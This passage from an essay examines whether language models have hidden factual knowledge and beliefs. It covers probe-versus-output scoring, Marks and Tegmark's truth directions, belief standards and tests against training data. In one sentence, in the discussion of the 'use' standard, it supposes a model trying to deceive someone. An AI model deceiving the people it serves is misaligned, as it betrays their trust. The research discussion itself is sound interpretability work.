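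They measure knowledge by how well a score ranks these answers:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external one. The researchers used a linear probe as the internal score and tried three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked.

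One of their examples is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B, leaving out the length-adjusted score.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
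| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

For all three models and all four kinds of question, the probe ranked answers better than the best external score did. The relative gap averaged 40% (for example, 70% of pairs in the right order instead of 50%) and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the gap, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

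In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter rule, which also required that no other wording of the answer had appeared and that the answer's probability was below 0.01. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 attempts, so some of the missing answers may be rare rather than impossible for the model to produce.

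Gekhman and colleagues call these cases perfect knowledge, which seems too strong. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first but gave it only a 0.465 probability of being correct. An answer can rank first even if the model doesn't believe any of the candidates. The right answer can also rank first by luck. With one right candidate and four wrong ones, random scores would put the right one first a fifth of the time. Luck probably explains little for the questions about spouses, which had more than 200 candidates on average, judging by the number of answers the researchers had to grade.

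The practical gain was modest. When the models answered by picking the most likely word at each step, they were right 21.2% of the time. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%, although the samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions. Adding the correct answer to the samples by hand raised accuracy to 32.0%.

### Whether the probe added the knowledge

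The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 questions that did not overlap with the test, so it can't have learned from them who made the Volvo B58. They trained it mostly on questions that the model answered correctly, so that it would learn to compare answers to the same question instead of learning which questions are easy for the model. The model generated the wrong answers, which made them plausible.

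A probe could still learn a general rule that helps with new questions. In the Volvo example, the rule "prefer an answer that shares a word with the question" also puts all eight pairs in the right order, without any knowledge of buses. The external scores don't rule this out, because they involve no training. It would be fairer to train a second probe on the text of the questions and answers alone, and a third on the output scores.

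Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote their own answers, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness on new kinds of data at least as well as probes on activations did. *Masked by Consensus* cites a similar result by Xiao and colleagues (2025), in which predictors trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as probes trained on one model's activations. If a probe on Llama's activations ranked Gemma's answers as well as a probe on Gemma's own activations did, the ranking would be poor evidence of knowledge specific to Gemma.

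Still, surface rules are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because it is hard to think of one that would pick out an obscure person's spouse from 200 names. The models' activations probably contain some factual information that is poorly reflected in their output scores, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Four standards for a belief

A representation can meet each of Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements for a belief to a greater or lesser degree.

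Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to be right. They justify this requirement by saying that the beliefs should explain the model's success, and false beliefs rarely would. The probe on Qwen3-0.6B meets it, with about 90% of its verdicts correct, but only for arguments whose premises are in the prompt. Gekhman's questions were deliberately hard, so low scores on them don't count against the models. Accuracy on easy facts is also the requirement that rival features meet most easily, as the table about capitals shows.

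Coherence means that beliefs obey logic and probability and don't depend on wording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same score as "the dog is to the left of the cup". If a probe gives two statements probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, it should give the statement that joins them with "and" a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. The failures on negated sentences violate this requirement. The 2026 probe did much better, with an AUC of 0.994 on conclusions with added negations, though on a different task. For contrast-consistent search, consistent scores for a statement and its negation are poor evidence of coherence, because the method trains the probe to produce them.

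Uniformity means that the same decoding works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence against it from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who looked for directions in activation space that separate true from false statements. The direction could differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. Suppose, for example, that the average true activation minus the average false one is (1, 1) for plain statements and (−1, 1) for negated ones. Their dot product is 0, so a probe along (1, 1) is useless on negated statements. A probe along (0, 1) would work on both, so a failure to generalise doesn't rule out a shared direction. Marks and Tegmark also considered that models might represent truth separately for each type of statement, with no common feature.

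Use means that the model relies on the representation as a person relies on a belief. The most relevant result is again from Marks and Tegmark, who asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true and changed its activations along a direction that separated true from false statements. These edits could make the model treat true statements as false and false ones as true, which is good evidence that the direction affects the answer. But the model had to answer "true" or "false", so the edits may have changed the answer it was about to give rather than what it takes to be true about Paris.

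A harder test would ask a practical question that doesn't mention truth. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, someone is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an edit makes the model treat "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should recommend the newspaper. Such tests are difficult to design in general because a model's behavior depends on its aims as well as its beliefs, and a model that is trying to deceive someone needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does.

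The best evidence for the four standards comes from different probes, tasks and models. Some language models plausibly have representations that are partly like beliefs, but no single representation in these studies has undergone demanding tests of all four standards.

### From true belief to knowledge

Most philosophers would not call a belief knowledge if it is true only by luck. Suppose a model was trained on no text about a certain village and places it in France because its name sounds French. If the village is in France, the model is right, but it would have placed a Swiss village with a French name in France just as confidently.

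Asking about facts that are hard to guess rules out many lucky answers, which is why Gekhman and colleagues asked about spouses rather than capitals, of which there are only about 200. Related questions also help. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France should also place Paris in France, a check that Gekhman and colleagues left to later work. For the village, a model that learned the fact from a description of the area may be able to name a neighbouring town, while one that guessed from the name probably can't.

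The most direct evidence would come from the training text. *LUMOS* (2026) criticises research on both outputs and activations for rarely checking its conclusions against the training data. With access to that data, researchers could find the documents that mention the village, train a small model without them, and see whether it still has the belief. If it does, it must have inferred the belief from something else, such as the village's name. Researchers could also change the documents to place the village in Switzerland and see whether the belief changes too, which would show that it came from those documents.

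This would still not be enough if the documents were unreliable. A model that took a true claim from a page of invented ones would be right by luck, even though its belief had a clear source. People learn most of their geography from texts they can't check, so dependence on text doesn't rule out knowledge. Knowledge depends on whether the model tends to absorb claims from reliable sources and not from unreliable ones. Researchers could test this by planting equally frequent false claims in both kinds of source and comparing how many from each the model comes to believe.
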